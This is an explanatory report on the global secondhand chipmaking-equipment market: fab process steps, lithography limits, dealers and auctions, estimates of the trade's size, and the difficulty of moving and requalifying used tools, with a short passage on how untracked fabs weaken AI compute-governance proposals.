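# The trade in secondhand chipmaking equipment and how far controls can follow it

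## How chip factories are equipped and why their machines are resold

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry calls the machines inside it tools, and making a single chip takes more than a hundred different ones. Five main toolmakers supply most of them: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A tool often outlasts its first owner's need for it and is then resold to another fab in a worldwide secondhand market. Governments that want to limit who can make advanced chips do so largely by limiting who can buy the tools, but a decision about the first sale does not determine where a tool will be ten years later.

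### One layer at a time

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, often dozens, and a fab builds each layer by running the wafer through much the same cycle. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 divides the cycle into seven steps and puts the time from bare wafer to finished chips at up to six months.

The cycle starts with a deposition tool, which lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Some of these tools grow the film from reacting gases (chemical vapor deposition), and others knock atoms off a solid target onto the wafer (sputtering). A second machine, the track, then spreads a light-sensitive coating called photoresist over the film.

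The wafer then enters the lithography tool, where light passes through a mask, or reticle, that carries the pattern for one layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the photoresist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next chip. Steppers, the older type, expose each field in a single flash, while scanners sweep a narrow band of light across it. In the most common kind of photoresist, light makes the exposed areas soluble (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The track bakes and develops the wafer, washing away the soluble parts and leaving the rest as a stencil.

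An etcher removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Dry etchers use reactive gases, and wet etchers use chemical baths. On some layers, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which is how a fab creates transistors. Thermal tools then heat the wafer to repair the damage to the crystal. Other machines strip the leftover photoresist and clean the surface, and polishing tools grind the wafer flat before the next layer goes on. Throughout the process, inspection and metrology tools, KLA's specialty, look for defects and measure whether lines have the right width and whether each layer lines up with the one below.

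Once the last layer is done, a prober presses fine needles onto the contacts of each chip while a tester runs signals through it. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies, and packaging machines mount the good ones on a small board that connects them to the rest of a device. A handler feeds the packaged chips to a tester for a final check. SEMI, the industry's trade association, tracks testers, handlers, probers and packaging machines separately from the tools that process wafers.

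A buyer needs a whole set of compatible tools, and one missing type can stop a production line. Lithography gets most of the attention because it determines how small the features on a chip can be.

### Wafer sizes and nodes

Fabs differ first in wafer diameter, which is commonly 150, 200 or 300 mm. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so each pass through a tool yields more than twice as many chips of the same size. Most tools handle only one diameter, although ASML sells a few scanners in versions for both. Emerald Greig, an executive at the reseller SurplusGLOBAL, wrote in SEMI's *200mm wafers* (2021) that about 200 fabs still ran 200 mm wafers and made up roughly a quarter of the world's wafer capacity. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, fabs use 300 mm wafers widely for newer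 processes, from about 90 nm downward, and exclusively for logic chips at 40 nm and below.

Those nanometer figures are nodes, the labels for successive generations of manufacturing process. They once tracked the size of real features on the chip, but no particular part of a "7 nm" chip measures 7 nm. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025), the labels lost their link to physical size below about 14 nm, because progress came more from new transistor designs and the names came more from marketing.

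A chip's node is still a useful guide to its purpose. According to the OECD, the 180 to 250 nm processes remain relevant for power and analog chips, and the 90 to 150 nm processes for power management. Radio-frequency chips and microcontrollers (the small processors that run appliances, cars and industrial machines) are made at 45 to 80 nm, and many microcontrollers are also made at 22 to 40 nm. Most capacity between 6 and 22 nm is used for memory. The 3, 4 and 5 nm nodes are used for phone processors, server processors and the accelerators that train and run AI models in data centers. A process of 28 nm or older usually counts as mature, but sources differ on the boundary. The OECD sets it at 20 nm for logic chips, while the Select Committee classes everything at 16/14 nm and below as advanced.

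### What each class of lithography tool can print

The smallest feature a lithography tool can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything the fab can gain by tuning the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures both give finer patterns, and toolmakers have pursued each in turn.

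| Class | Light source | Wavelength | Finest feature in one exposure, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | mercury lamp | 365 nm | 220 nm |
| KrF | krypton-fluoride laser | 248 nm | 80 nm |
| Dry ArF | argon-fluoride laser | 193 nm | 65 nm |
| Immersion ArF | the same laser, through water | 193 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV (extreme ultraviolet) | tin plasma | 13.5 nm | 13 nm; about 8 nm on the newest machines |

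The i-line, KrF and immersion figures come from ASML's *Light and lasers*, and the dry ArF figure comes from its product page, *DUV lithography systems*. DUV, or deep ultraviolet, usually means the KrF and ArF classes together. The 13 nm figure for EUV comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* and applies to machines with a numerical aperture of 0.33. For ASML's newest EUV machines, which have an aperture of 0.55, the formula gives about 8 nm. The table describes modern machines of each class, and many secondhand ones print much coarser features. ASML launched its PAS 5500 platform in 1991 and still refurbishes it. GlobalSpec's *ASML Optics Datasheets for Lithography Equipment* lists one PAS 5500 i-line stepper for mass production at 400 nm and a dry ArF model at 90 nm.

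The step from dry to immersion matters most for export policy. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that a film of water between the last lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35. With the same laser, this shrinks the smallest feature by at least a quarter. Dividing the 193 nm wavelength by 1.35 gives 143 nm, so a 38 nm feature implies a k₁ of about 0.27. The theoretical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25, so immersion scanners are close to the limit of what one exposure can do.

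Fabs get past that limit by multiple patterning, splitting one dense layer over several rounds of exposure, deposition and etching. This makes production slower and more complex. A 7 nm process can take up to 34 patterning steps with DUV tools, against nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. Each added step can introduce a defect or a misalignment, and requires etching and deposition capacity as well as scanner time.

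Multiple patterning allows the same immersion scanner to be used at several nodes. The OECD associates immersion tools with processes of 40 nm and below, and the Select Committee notes that two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, are useful for 28 nm production and can also help a fab reach 7 nm. The OECD treats EUV as necessary at 5 nm and below, whereas Tom's Hardware says that DUV tools can be pushed to 5 nm at enormous cost. Both can be right if the OECD means commercial production, since the obstacle Tom's Hardware describes is cost.

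The newest fabs also use older classes of scanner. A leading-edge chip may need EUV for only its most intricate layers, and the fab can print many of the others with dry scanners, which cost less to buy and maintain. A used KrF scanner in a factory is therefore weak evidence of how advanced the factory's chips are.

### Why owners sell

Greig says SurplusGLOBAL looks for large packages of tools when a chipmaker moves to a new node, switches from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, or changes its product line. Memory makers are a typical source because their business depends on constant node upgrades. The machines they give up may still work well but be unable to meet the tolerances of the next process, or they may take up cleanroom space that the owner wants for something else.

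Semiconductor Engineering's *200mm Equipment Shortfall* (2016) traces much of the modern trade to the move by many chipmakers from 200 mm to 300 mm fabs, which put more 200 mm tools on the open market than buyers wanted. "We used to throw that [200mm] equipment away," a director at the auction and appraisal firm EquipNet recalled. By 2016 the surplus had become a shortage, because demand for sensors, automotive chips and communications chips had revived 200 mm production. Applied Materials, ASML and Lam had gone back to building new 200 mm tools.

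When a fab closes or its owner goes bankrupt, its entire set of tools, already matched to one another, can come up for sale at once. Semiconductor Engineering's *The 200mm Equipment Scramble*, written a little later in the same shortage, lists buying entire fabs from advanced chipmakers among the few options open to 200 mm producers.

Corporate upheaval does not always bring tools to market, though. After many mergers in 2015 left chipmakers with excess capacity, resellers expected many machines to come up for sale, but few did. Greig reported at the time that owners were keeping their tools and transferring them to other fabs. Such transfers involve no sale that an outsider could notice.

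### Why the old machines stay useful

ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, though it has a commercial interest in the figure because it earns money from refurbishing and servicing old machines. Older machines remain in demand because many chips gain little from smaller features.

Physics limits how small many components in power and analog chips can be. A power transistor has to block a high voltage and carry a heavy current, which sets a minimum size that finer lithography cannot reduce. Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or radio waves, often need components large enough to match one another closely and keep noise down. Digital logic gains more from shrinking because a smaller switch is usually faster and uses less power.

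The argument for making microcontrollers on older nodes is mostly financial. Microcontrollers are digital, so a newer node would shrink them, but it would also raise design costs and make yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) less predictable. Walter Ng of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that the business case for the newest nodes may be weak for most applications unless they need the highest performance. A fab that has already written off the cost of its tools can also sell at prices that a newly equipped competitor would struggle to match.

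Chips made on 200 mm wafers go into a wide range of products. In 2016 an Applied Materials manager said that a smartphone contained about 90 chips and that 80% of them came from 200 mm wafers. He was selling 200 mm tools, and the share has probably changed since. Some newer technologies have also developed on the smaller wafers, and Greig mentions silicon carbide, a material for high-power switches. ASML's *Refurbished systems* promotes rebuilt PAS 5500 machines for sensors, photonics and microscopic mechanical devices, and promises support through 2035 and beyond.

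### Uncontrolled capacity

Chipmaking tools last a long time and are often resold, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what the world's fabs can produce. Uncontrolled capacity is chip production that no government outside the host country licenses, inspects or can reliably count. It is not necessarily illegal or a cause for concern. For example, a small fab that makes pressure sensors on thirty-year-old steppers may fit the definition.

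Fabs are hard to count accurately. The OECD's database lists 1,433, of which 1,326 are in production, but it relies largely on commercial data that include estimates and educated guesses. For that reason, the OECD does not give confidence intervals for its capacity figures. It also warns that the data probably undercount China's capacity because of limited transparency and late reporting. The data do not show the chip type for 375 fabs.

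The uncertainty is greatest at mature nodes. The database lists 48 fabs that can make logic chips below 20 nm, and almost all of them make nothing else. Of the 244 that can make mature logic, about three quarters can also make other types, so their output can shift with the market. An outside government that knew where every mature fab was would still not know what each one was making in a given year.

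Several AI governance proposals work only if the factories able to make the relevant chips are few and known. Export controls on AI chips are weaker if buyers can get substitutes from a fab the controls don't reach. Safety mechanisms built into chips, such as functions that limit or report how someone uses them, exist only if the manufacturer includes them. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro take this idea furthest. They propose processors that run a program only if it carries a mathematical proof, checked by the hardware, that it meets set safety rules. Their scheme also covers production. Chip plants would sell no processors without provable safety checks, and physical security requirements would prevent "rogue GPU creation". But a fab outside the scheme could make processors that don't check for proofs. International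 agreements to limit AI computing would have the same gap. The size of this gap depends on how capable a fab someone could assemble from secondhand machines.

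## Who buys and sells used tools, and how large the trade is

Buyers can get used chipmaking machines from the chipmaker that last ran them, the toolmaker that built them, or one of several kinds of middleman. Few of these sales appear in public accounts, so estimates of the trade's size for a single year vary almost fivefold.

### Chipmakers and toolmakers

Most used tools enter the market as chipmakers' surplus, and selling them recovers part of the purchase price. Some chipmakers sell directly. Infineon, a German maker of power and automotive chips, has an "Equipment Trade" department with its own website, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Namdar and Saénz, 2024). Other chipmakers give resale little attention, since sorting and valuing an old component may bring in a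 few hundred dollars, while engineers who improve yields can save millions. Owners often scrap equipment and parts they have been keeping in warehouses, according to a DigitalToday (2026) article about the South Korean reseller SurplusGLOBAL.

Toolmakers buy back their own old machines, refurbish them and resell them, and can then earn more from servicing and upgrades. Handling resale also gives them more control over competition from used tools, which may be another motive. Namdar and Saénz point out that used tools can bring competition to parts of the market with few suppliers, and so get buyers better terms on new machines.

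It is hard to tell how much toolmakers earn from resale. Most have buy-back and refurbishing programs but don't report the revenue separately, according to *Secondary Semiconductor Equipment Market Trends 2022* (2022) by Moov, an Arizona-based online marketplace for used tools. Lam Research reports upgrades, "non-leading edge equipment" and customer support as one category, which made up 35% of its revenue in mid-2022. Applied Materials includes its 200 mm equipment in a services division, which also sells consulting and factory software. That division brought in about 22% of the company's 2021 sales. Both companies had resumed building new 200 mm tools by then, so even a detailed breakdown of "legacy" sales would include both new and used machines.

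### Leasing companies, dealers and brokers

A leasing company buys a tool and rents it to a chipmaker, earning the rent and, when the lease ends, the machine's resale price. Leasing companies also buy idle machines from advanced chipmakers and resell them to makers of simpler chips, according to a spring 2022 Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. The article quotes two Japanese examples, Mitsubishi HC Capital and Sumitomo Mitsui Finance and Leasing, each partly owned by a large banking group. During a lease, the leasing company owns the tool while the chipmaker uses it, so ownership records alone don't show who is using the tool.

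Dealers buy tools for their own stock and aim to resell them for more. They pay for storage and risk prices falling before they find a buyer. SurplusGLOBAL, a large dealer, has traded more than 60,000 tools in 26 years, or about 2,300 a year on average, according to DigitalToday. 박 (2026) reports in the newspaper Electronic Times, in *세계 최대 반도체 중고장비·부품 마켓, 용인서 문 연다*, that the company has finished a new building of 13,000 pyeong (about 43,000 square meters) in Yongin, in South Korea's chipmaking belt. One whole floor is for parts, some of which come from machines the company takes apart. SEMI also describes this business.

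A dealer can avoid some of the risk by selling on consignment, where the owner keeps the tool until it sells and the dealer takes a commission. Other brokers hold no stock. They match buyers with sellers and earn a commission or the difference between the two prices.

These brokers have a poor reputation, at least among competitors such as Moov. In *A Burgeoning Secondary SME Market is Inevitable* (SME stands for semiconductor manufacturing equipment), Moov's chief executive, Zhou, complains of outdated listings and long chains of intermediaries between buyers and a machine's owner. Sellers usually offer tools "as is", so the buyer pays for refurbishment and takes the risk that a machine doesn't work. Moov adds that chipmakers report tools arriving broken, incomplete or months late. Namdar and Saénz describe similar problems, drawing on earlier academic work. Many traders prefer secrecy,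 prices are hard to see, and sellers share little about a tool's maintenance and repair history. Toolmakers also assign different product numbers to identical items, and descriptions change as an item moves through the supply chain. As a result, buyers may miss a machine that is for sale, and investigators may not realize that two listings describe the same one.

### Marketplaces and auctions

Some trading websites do little more than advertise. Namdar and Saénz describe 4Semi as an online directory and Machinio as a site that introduces dealers to new buyers. Moov handles more of the transaction. It arranges inspection and shipping and offers buyers a satisfaction guarantee, so its business depends on sales going through.

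SurplusGLOBAL launched a marketplace, SemiMarket, in February 2025. By May 2026 the site listed more than 2,000 tools and 200,000 parts with a combined value of about $1 billion, according to SurplusGLOBAL (2026). The average tool was therefore valued at no more than about $500,000, far below the price of a new advanced scanner. These figures deserve some caution because the company announced 20,000 tools in March, then cut the number to 2,000 in its correction, *稿件更正* (2026).

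Auctions suit an owner who wants to clear out many machines by a fixed date. SemiMarket held its first online auction from March 25 to April 9, 2026, offering 227 used tools from an international company that packages and tests chips under contract. More than 40 buyers took part, from South Korea, China, Singapore, Malaysia, the United States and Europe. SurplusGLOBAL says the tools sold for about 70% more than they would have through offline sales or a limited network of contacts, but it was advertising the service and did not publish the prices behind the comparison. A higher price is still plausible, because more buyers were competing for the tools than the few a broker might call.

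SurplusGLOBAL plans to auction steppers and scanners as well. It hopes to sell about $20 million of equipment and parts by auction in 2026 and $50 million in 2027. Even the larger sum would be a small part of a trade worth billions. The company now works as a dealer, consignment agent, marketplace operator and auctioneer, so it may never have owned a tool that it sold.

### Who buys used tools

Namdar and Saénz conclude that the main buyers of used tools are research departments, start-ups and universities. They say large companies rarely buy used tools for production because doing so would require extensive changes to the production process. They have little evidence for this. Their study draws on interviews with seven executives, and they attribute the point about large companies to only one interviewee, who named Texas Instruments and TSMC as examples.

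Other sources describe many purchases for production. A representative of a "prominent chipmaker" told Nikkei Asia that the company would have preferred new machines but bought used ones because it could get them quickly. Chinese chipmakers have used secondhand machines to make up for limits on the supply of foreign equipment, according to *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* (김, 2026), also in the Electronic Times. Moov reports that 200 mm tools account for about 47% of spending on its marketplace, 300 mm tools for 22% and 150 mm tools for 21%. Few university laboratories process 300 mm wafers, so a good part of that 22% probably comes from commercial fabs. The interviewee may well be right about the largest chipmakers, but smaller and mature-node producers seem to be regular customers.

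The interviews give more detail on which machines resell easily. Standard tools fit many production lines, but a tool customized for a particular product often carries its owner's "recipe", the settings and programming for making that product. Concern about intellectual property can keep such a tool off the market. Some buyers need a specific old model. One interviewee said that certain chips for long-lived systems, such as Boeing's aircraft, have to be made on exactly the same equipment as the originals. Aircraft and tanks may need compatible replacement chips for up to 25 years.

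### What sellers list online

Namdar and Saénz also searched nine websites, including Moov, Machinio, EquipNet and Infineon's sales site, for six types of used equipment. They found 7,927 listings covering 2010 to March 2024.

| Type of tool | Listings |
|---|---|
| Wafer cleaning | 3,150 |
| Metrology | 1,932 |
| Dicing (cutting wafers into chips) | 1,236 |
| Bonding (attaching and wiring chips) | 1,088 |
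| Deposition | 344 |
| Lithography | 177 |

The study argues that standard tools for packaging and assembly have the highest resale potential. Its own count of listings does not clearly support this, since 64% are for cleaning and metrology tools, which fabs use while processing wafers. But listings do not measure what buyers purchase, and many unsold machines can be a sign of weak demand.

The table is only a rough guide for other reasons too. The study's text lists wafer cleaning among the rarest categories, at 1% of listings, but its table shows it as the most common. One site, Fabsurplus, supplied about two thirds of the listings, so its listing practices strongly affect the totals. The six types exclude etchers and ion implanters, so lithography's 2% is not its share of the whole trade. Some of the older machines may have sold long ago, and a machine that several brokers advertised could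 appear more than once.

The lithography listings matter most for export policy. A single dealer, CSI Semi, accounted for 135 of the 177. Only 36 listings, about one in five, gave a location. Of these, 25 were in a group the study calls East Asia/Pacific, three were in the United States, three were in Ireland, and the rest were in Germany, South Korea and Singapore. An official searching these websites would also have learned nothing about lithography tools that owners sold privately.

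### Estimates of the size of the trade

A common rule of thumb is that used-equipment sales equal 5 to 10% of new sales. Moov applied this ratio to SEMI's forecast that chipmakers would spend $117.5 billion on new equipment in 2022 and estimated used sales at $5.9 to $11.8 billion. Namdar and Saénz repeat the rule, but neither they nor Moov explains where it comes from.

Moov suspected the result was too low. In September 2022 it asked 80 employees of chip manufacturers, mostly in engineering and procurement, what share of their equipment budget went to used tools. Multiplying SEMI's forecast by the low and high ends of their answers gave an estimate of $12.4 to $28.2 billion, which implies shares of about 11 and 24%.

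The calculation gives too low a result because SEMI's forecast covers only new equipment, whereas the respondents gave used tools as a share of their whole budget. If used tools make up 24% of a budget, new tools make up 76%, so used spending is 24/76, or about 32%, of new spending. With this correction, Moov's range would be roughly $14 to $37 billion.

A more serious problem probably biases the estimate upward instead. Moov doesn't mention weighting answers by company size, so an engineer at a small fab may have counted as much as a buyer at TSMC. A few giant companies account for much of the spending on new equipment. If they buy few used tools, the average answer overstates the used share of total spending. Respondents may also have been unusually interested in used equipment, since Moov runs a marketplace for it.

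Zhou also estimates the market's potential value by multiplying spending on new equipment by the fair market value of used tools (presumably as a fraction of the new price) and by the share of capacity standing unused. This gives about $50 billion worth of machines that could be sold, of which he thinks $5 to $8 billion worth are sold each year. Namdar and Saénz report an annual trade of at least $10 billion that might approach $50 billion, but they cite a 2022 article by Zhou, so their figures are not independent of Moov's.

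Commercial market reports are even less useful. The Business Research Company's *Used Semiconductor Equipment Global Market Report 2026* (2026) puts the market at $4.55 billion in 2025 and forecasts $10.59 billion for 2030. It defines these figures as sales by the makers of goods, excluding resales further along the supply chain. Taken literally, that definition would leave out most of the secondhand trade.

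In March 2026 the same firm issued a press release with very different numbers (The Business Research Company, 2026). It forecasts a world total of just over $2 billion in 2030, but also $10 billion for Asia-Pacific alone. It values used lithography tools at $6 billion and calls this 30% of the total, which implies a world market of $20 billion. It also attributes growth in used chipmaking equipment partly to the growing prevalence of chronic and infectious diseases, which is apparently text left over from a report on another industry.

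| Source | Year | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | around 2020 | 5–8 | Moov's estimate of annual sales |
| Moov, rule of thumb | 2022 | 5.9–11.8 | 5–10% of new-equipment sales |
| Moov, survey | 2022 | 12.4–28.2 | budget shares from 80 respondents |
| The Business Research Company, report | 2030 | 10.59 | forecast, excluding resales along the supply chain |
| The Business Research Company, press release | 2030 | 2 or 20 | stated total, or total implied by lithography's share |

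The trade is probably worth between $5 billion and the low tens of billions of dollars a year, but none of these estimates comes from adding up recorded sales. The rule of thumb that used sales equal 5 to 10 percent of new sales is also a poor guide to changes from year to year. SEMI (2026) forecasts $165.9 billion in new-equipment sales for 2026, which would imply $8.3 to $16.6 billion in used sales. But much of the recent growth in new sales comes from machines for the newest logic and memory chips. Zhou also expects the secondhand market to move in the opposite direction from the market for new tools, since chipmakers release more machines when business is slow.

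It is also unclear how concentrated the trade is. Moov and Zhou call it fragmented, but MarketPublishers' *Global Used Semiconductor Equipment and Parts Market Research Report 2026* (2026) puts the ten largest companies' share of 2023 revenue at about 71%. Both could be true if a few large sellers take in most of the money and many small brokers handle the remaining deals. The 71% could also be too high if it misses direct sales between fabs and deals through small brokers, which are the hardest to find.

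### Sales that ASML reports

Data on the trade are generally lacking, but ASML publishes the number of used lithography systems it sells. It sold 38 used and 380 new systems in 2024, and 27 used and 300 new systems in 2025, according to ASML (2026). Used sales were therefore 10% of new sales by number of machines in 2024 and 9% in 2025. These figures are close to the top of the rule of thumb's range, but that rule refers to money, and the used share of ASML's revenue is probably much smaller because new EUV machines are so expensive.

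ASML sold 12 used systems in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second (ASML, 2026). It sold eight more in the third (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). The nine-month total of 25 nearly matched that for all of 2025. With so few machines, one large order can change the trend, and the count alone does not show whether sales depended more on demand or on the supply of machines worth refurbishing.

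These figures cover only machines that ASML itself resold, so they exclude scanners that pass from one fab to another directly or through a dealer. They also do not identify models or buyers. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, ASML sold 45 immersion scanners, but the published totals do not show whether any of the eight refurbished machines was among them.

### Prices in two shortages

Used-tool prices depend heavily on how long buyers must wait for new tools. In the shortage that began during the COVID-19 pandemic, the average wait for a new tool grew to 14 months by July 2021, up from three to six months in 2020, according to SEMI figures that Moov quotes. Chipmakers could get a used machine in about a month.

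Industry sources told Nikkei Asia that by spring 2022 used lithography machines cost twice as much as two years earlier, and a sales representative at Mitsubishi HC Capital said the prices of some items had risen fivefold. A few 200 mm tools more than 20 years old sold for as much as they had cost new. These reports come from people in the trade, who had an interest in talking prices up, and they don't show how the price of the average machine changed. But a seller, a leasing company and a buyer all described the same rush for used tools.

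Machines for 200 mm wafers were especially scarce. Toolmakers restarting production had to find new suppliers, update old designs and in some cases train new engineers. In a 2021 article for SEMI, SurplusGLOBAL argued that these costs would keep pushing up the price of new 200 mm tools, and that chipmakers unable to pay would continue to rely on independent suppliers. High prices drew some new machines onto the market. Nikon, for example, decided to release new i-line equipment by its 2024 fiscal year. New machines like these give buyers an alternative to used tools, which limits how far used prices can rise.

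In 2021 and 2022, much of the demand for used tools came from makers of chips for cars and appliances. AI is driving the 2026 shortage by increasing investment in advanced logic, memory and packaging. Some of the components that toolmakers need are also going to data centers first. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (August 2026), which relies largely on the Chinese outlet ijiwei, reports that waiting times have doubled to 12 months for ordinary etching and deposition tools and exceed 18 months for high-end packaging and testing equipment. ASML expects demand for its lithography systems to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028.

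Used machines are a less dependable way around the wait this time. 김 reports that fewer are reaching the market because chipmakers such as Samsung and SK hynix are reusing old tools in their own plants. Demand is also growing, as new fabs in India and Vietnam add to Chinese purchases. Both changes should push prices up, but there is less direct evidence of prices than in 2022. The 70% gain that SurplusGLOBAL reported in the spring covers only packaging tools, and it compares an online auction with other ways of selling, not 2026 with an earlier year.

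China is the largest buyer of chipmaking equipment overall, with 36.5% of world sales in 2025, according to SEMI data that TrendForce cites. It also accounted for 23% of ASML's system revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures China's share of used tools, which could be higher if export controls lead Chinese fabs to look for secondhand machines, or lower if foreign owners keep theirs. The Business Research Company puts the Chinese used market at $3 billion in 2025, but that number comes from the press release with the contradictory totals. Dealers' efforts to reach Chinese customers are better evidence of strong demand there. SurplusGLOBAL announced its first online auction at a trade fair in Shanghai, and in August it opened a storefront inside the messaging app WeChat, where Chinese buyers can search for tools and parts and send inquiries (SurplusGLOBAL, 2026).

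## Moving a machine or a whole production line to a new owner

Before a used tool can process wafers for its new owner, crews have to make it safe, take it apart, ship it, rebuild it and prove that it works. The job can fail at any of these steps. Anyone estimating the world's chipmaking capacity therefore needs to know what happens after a sale. One secondhand set of machines described below was making chips within about two years, while another took eight.

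### Shutdown, decontamination and storage

Before a plasma etcher leaves a 200 mm fab, a careful seller runs it one last time and records how fast it etches, how evenly it etches across the wafer and how many stray particles it leaves behind. The seller also lists the exact configuration, since two etchers with the same model name can have different numbers of chambers, different gas lines and different software. Once the crew cuts the power, nobody can properly repeat these tests until the machine is in another cleanroom with gas, cooling water and exhaust. The buyer therefore depends on the seller's records, but Namdar and Saénz found that sellers often keep these to themselves.

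Next, the crew flushes out the process gases, drains the coolant and cleans the chambers. Etching leaves chlorine or bromine compounds on the chamber walls, which can react with moist air to form acids that endanger workers and corrode the machine. An ion implanter may contain arsenic, and a wet bench (a row of chemical baths for cleaning or etching wafers) may have held hydrofluoric acid. SEMI publishes a safety guideline, S12, on decontaminating equipment, and a moving company usually wants a signed statement that the tool is clean before it sends people in.

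The seller also removes its process recipes. On older tools, the recipes often share a disk with the control software and the machine's calibration values, so a seller that pulls out the whole disk to protect its secrets may deliver a tool that won't start.

An etcher's vacuum pumps, chillers and some of its power supplies often stand on the floor below the cleanroom, connected to the main frame by long runs of pipe and cable. A crew emptying a building to a deadline can leave them behind, and a dealer may sell a good pump separately. The buyer then receives a main frame that looks complete in photographs but cannot run. Careful movers label every cable, seal the parts in bags with a drying agent and attach indicators that show whether a crate has been dropped or tilted. They quote for each job, and their prices rarely become public.

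Many tools then go into storage. Greig (2021) wrote that SurplusGLOBAL spent $65 to $100 million a year on equipment. It stored some machines for a month and many for a year or more. The company might later power on a tool in good condition, or have a toolmaker or another firm refurbish it. A machine can therefore sit in a warehouse for a year before anyone except its first owner sees it run. Meanwhile, rubber seals dry out, moisture corrodes exposed metal, and the batteries that preserve settings in some older controllers run down. During the 200 mm shortage of the late 2010s, Semiconductor Engineering reported that much of the equipment on sale was in bad shape. Large contract chipmakers were also buying tools and leaving them idle while they decided how to use them, so some purchases added no capacity.

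### Grades of refurbishment

Sellers use a handful of terms, often loosely, to describe a used tool's condition. The lowest grade is "as is". "Tested" and "working" rank above it and should mean that someone has recently run the machine under power. A "refurbished" tool should have been repaired, updated and tested to meet a stated specification, but buyers have to ask whether that is the toolmaker's original specification or a looser one that covers only the process they plan to run.

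Toolmakers' own programs usually offer the most thorough work, also in several grades. Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that it sells newly built systems for older nodes, cheaper systems that contain refurbished components, and fully refurbished machines. Tokyo Electron offers "certified refurbished" tools across several generations but is limited in how far it can upgrade its oldest models. KLA remanufactures older inspection and measurement tools. Refurbishing starts with a used machine sound enough to rebuild, which the trade calls a core. KLA and Tokyo Electron both complained that cores were running short, so even a toolmaker with the parts and engineers could not refurbish as many machines as customers wanted.

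Refurbishment can also make a tool better than it was when new. KLA fits old inspection machines with new computers, operating systems and solid-state lasers. Lam puts the control system from a newer product line on older tools. Applied Materials sells chambers of different sizes for its 200 mm equipment, and one of its managers explained why using the example of microphones made on silicon. An etcher cuts straight walls near the middle of the wafer, but the walls tilt toward the edge. When customers tightened the permitted tilt from 0.5 to 0.3 degrees, the usable area in the middle shrank, so Applied used a larger chamber for the same size of wafer.

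Upgrades like these make it harder to judge a fab from a list of its machines. The model number and year of manufacture describe the tool as it left the factory, but a later owner may have changed its chambers, lasers and software. It is just as easy to overestimate what the fab can do, because the list doesn't show which tools still need repair.

### Installation and test wafers

The buyer has to prepare the site before the crates arrive. Electricians match the power supply to the machine's voltage and frequency, and fitters run gas, water, vacuum and exhaust lines to where the machine will connect. Once the machine is in place, engineers level the frame, reconnect the modules, pump down the vacuum chambers and check for leaks.

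The new owner may discover only at this stage that a machine's configuration doesn't match what they need. A tool set up for 150 mm wafers needs different handling parts to hold 200 mm ones. An etcher with chlorine lines for cutting metal can't simply switch to the fluorine-based gases that cut silicon dioxide. Silicon carbide wafers let light through, so the lasers that some older machines use to find a wafer's edge don't detect them, and the owner has to replace the lasers before the machine can pick up wafers reliably.

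Engineers then calibrate the tool by comparing its readings of temperature, pressure and gas flow with those of reference instruments and correcting the differences. Next they qualify it, which means proving on test wafers that it does its job repeatedly. They start with blank wafers to check that the robot doesn't scratch them or shed particles. They then run wafers with a single film to measure how fast and how evenly the tool works. Finally, they run patterned wafers, whose circuits they can test electrically.

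A fab that already makes the product can qualify a newly installed machine faster by splitting a batch between it and a machine known to work well. If the two halves perform alike, the new machine is ready. A fab where every machine is newly installed has no such machine for comparison. When its first chips fail, the cause may be any of several hundred machines, the recipe, or the way two steps interact.

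Finding the cause takes time because the production process is so long. Namdar and Saénz report that it involves 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the chip, and that finishing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average. A fault that appears only in finished chips therefore takes about three months to detect. Namdar and Saénz also cite an estimate that a new fab, after about two years of construction, needs two to three years of operation to reach its best yields, which is enough time for roughly 8 to 13 consecutive production runs. Engineers shorten the wait by overlapping runs and testing short stretches of the process separately, but much of the delay remains however quickly the equipment is moved.

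### Why scanners are harder to move

The difficulty varies greatly by type of tool. Tom Salmon of SEMI told Semiconductor Engineering that refurbishing works for wet benches but not for lithography. He gave mainly economic reasons, saying that few machines were available and that independent refurbishers lacked the equipment to do the work at a price that made sense.

The machines' construction helps to explain the contrast. A wet bench consists mostly of tanks, pumps, heaters and a robot arm, and a competent workshop can replace nearly all of it. A dry etcher is harder to restore because it must hold a vacuum and deliver gas and radio-frequency power precisely. But fabs already replace the parts that plasma damages, and they take the chamber apart and reassemble it as routine maintenance.

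A scanner depends on a heavy lens assembly and on stages that position the mask and the wafer to within nanometers while both are moving. A knock, a change in temperature or a vibrating floor can spoil that precision, and restoring it takes special instruments and software that the toolmaker normally controls. Engineers also have to match a used scanner to the others on the production line, because every lens distorts the image slightly differently and layers printed by different scanners may not line up without correction. They can often add a single used etcher after testing only its own work.

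Salmon's "no" for lithography is too strong as a general rule, since ASML resold 27 used lithography systems in 2025. It better describes independent firms, which cannot easily do what ASML does. A buyer that ASML won't serve may still find a scanner for sale, but the machine is less likely to work when it arrives, and toolmakers' support matters again once it is running.

### What a whole line includes

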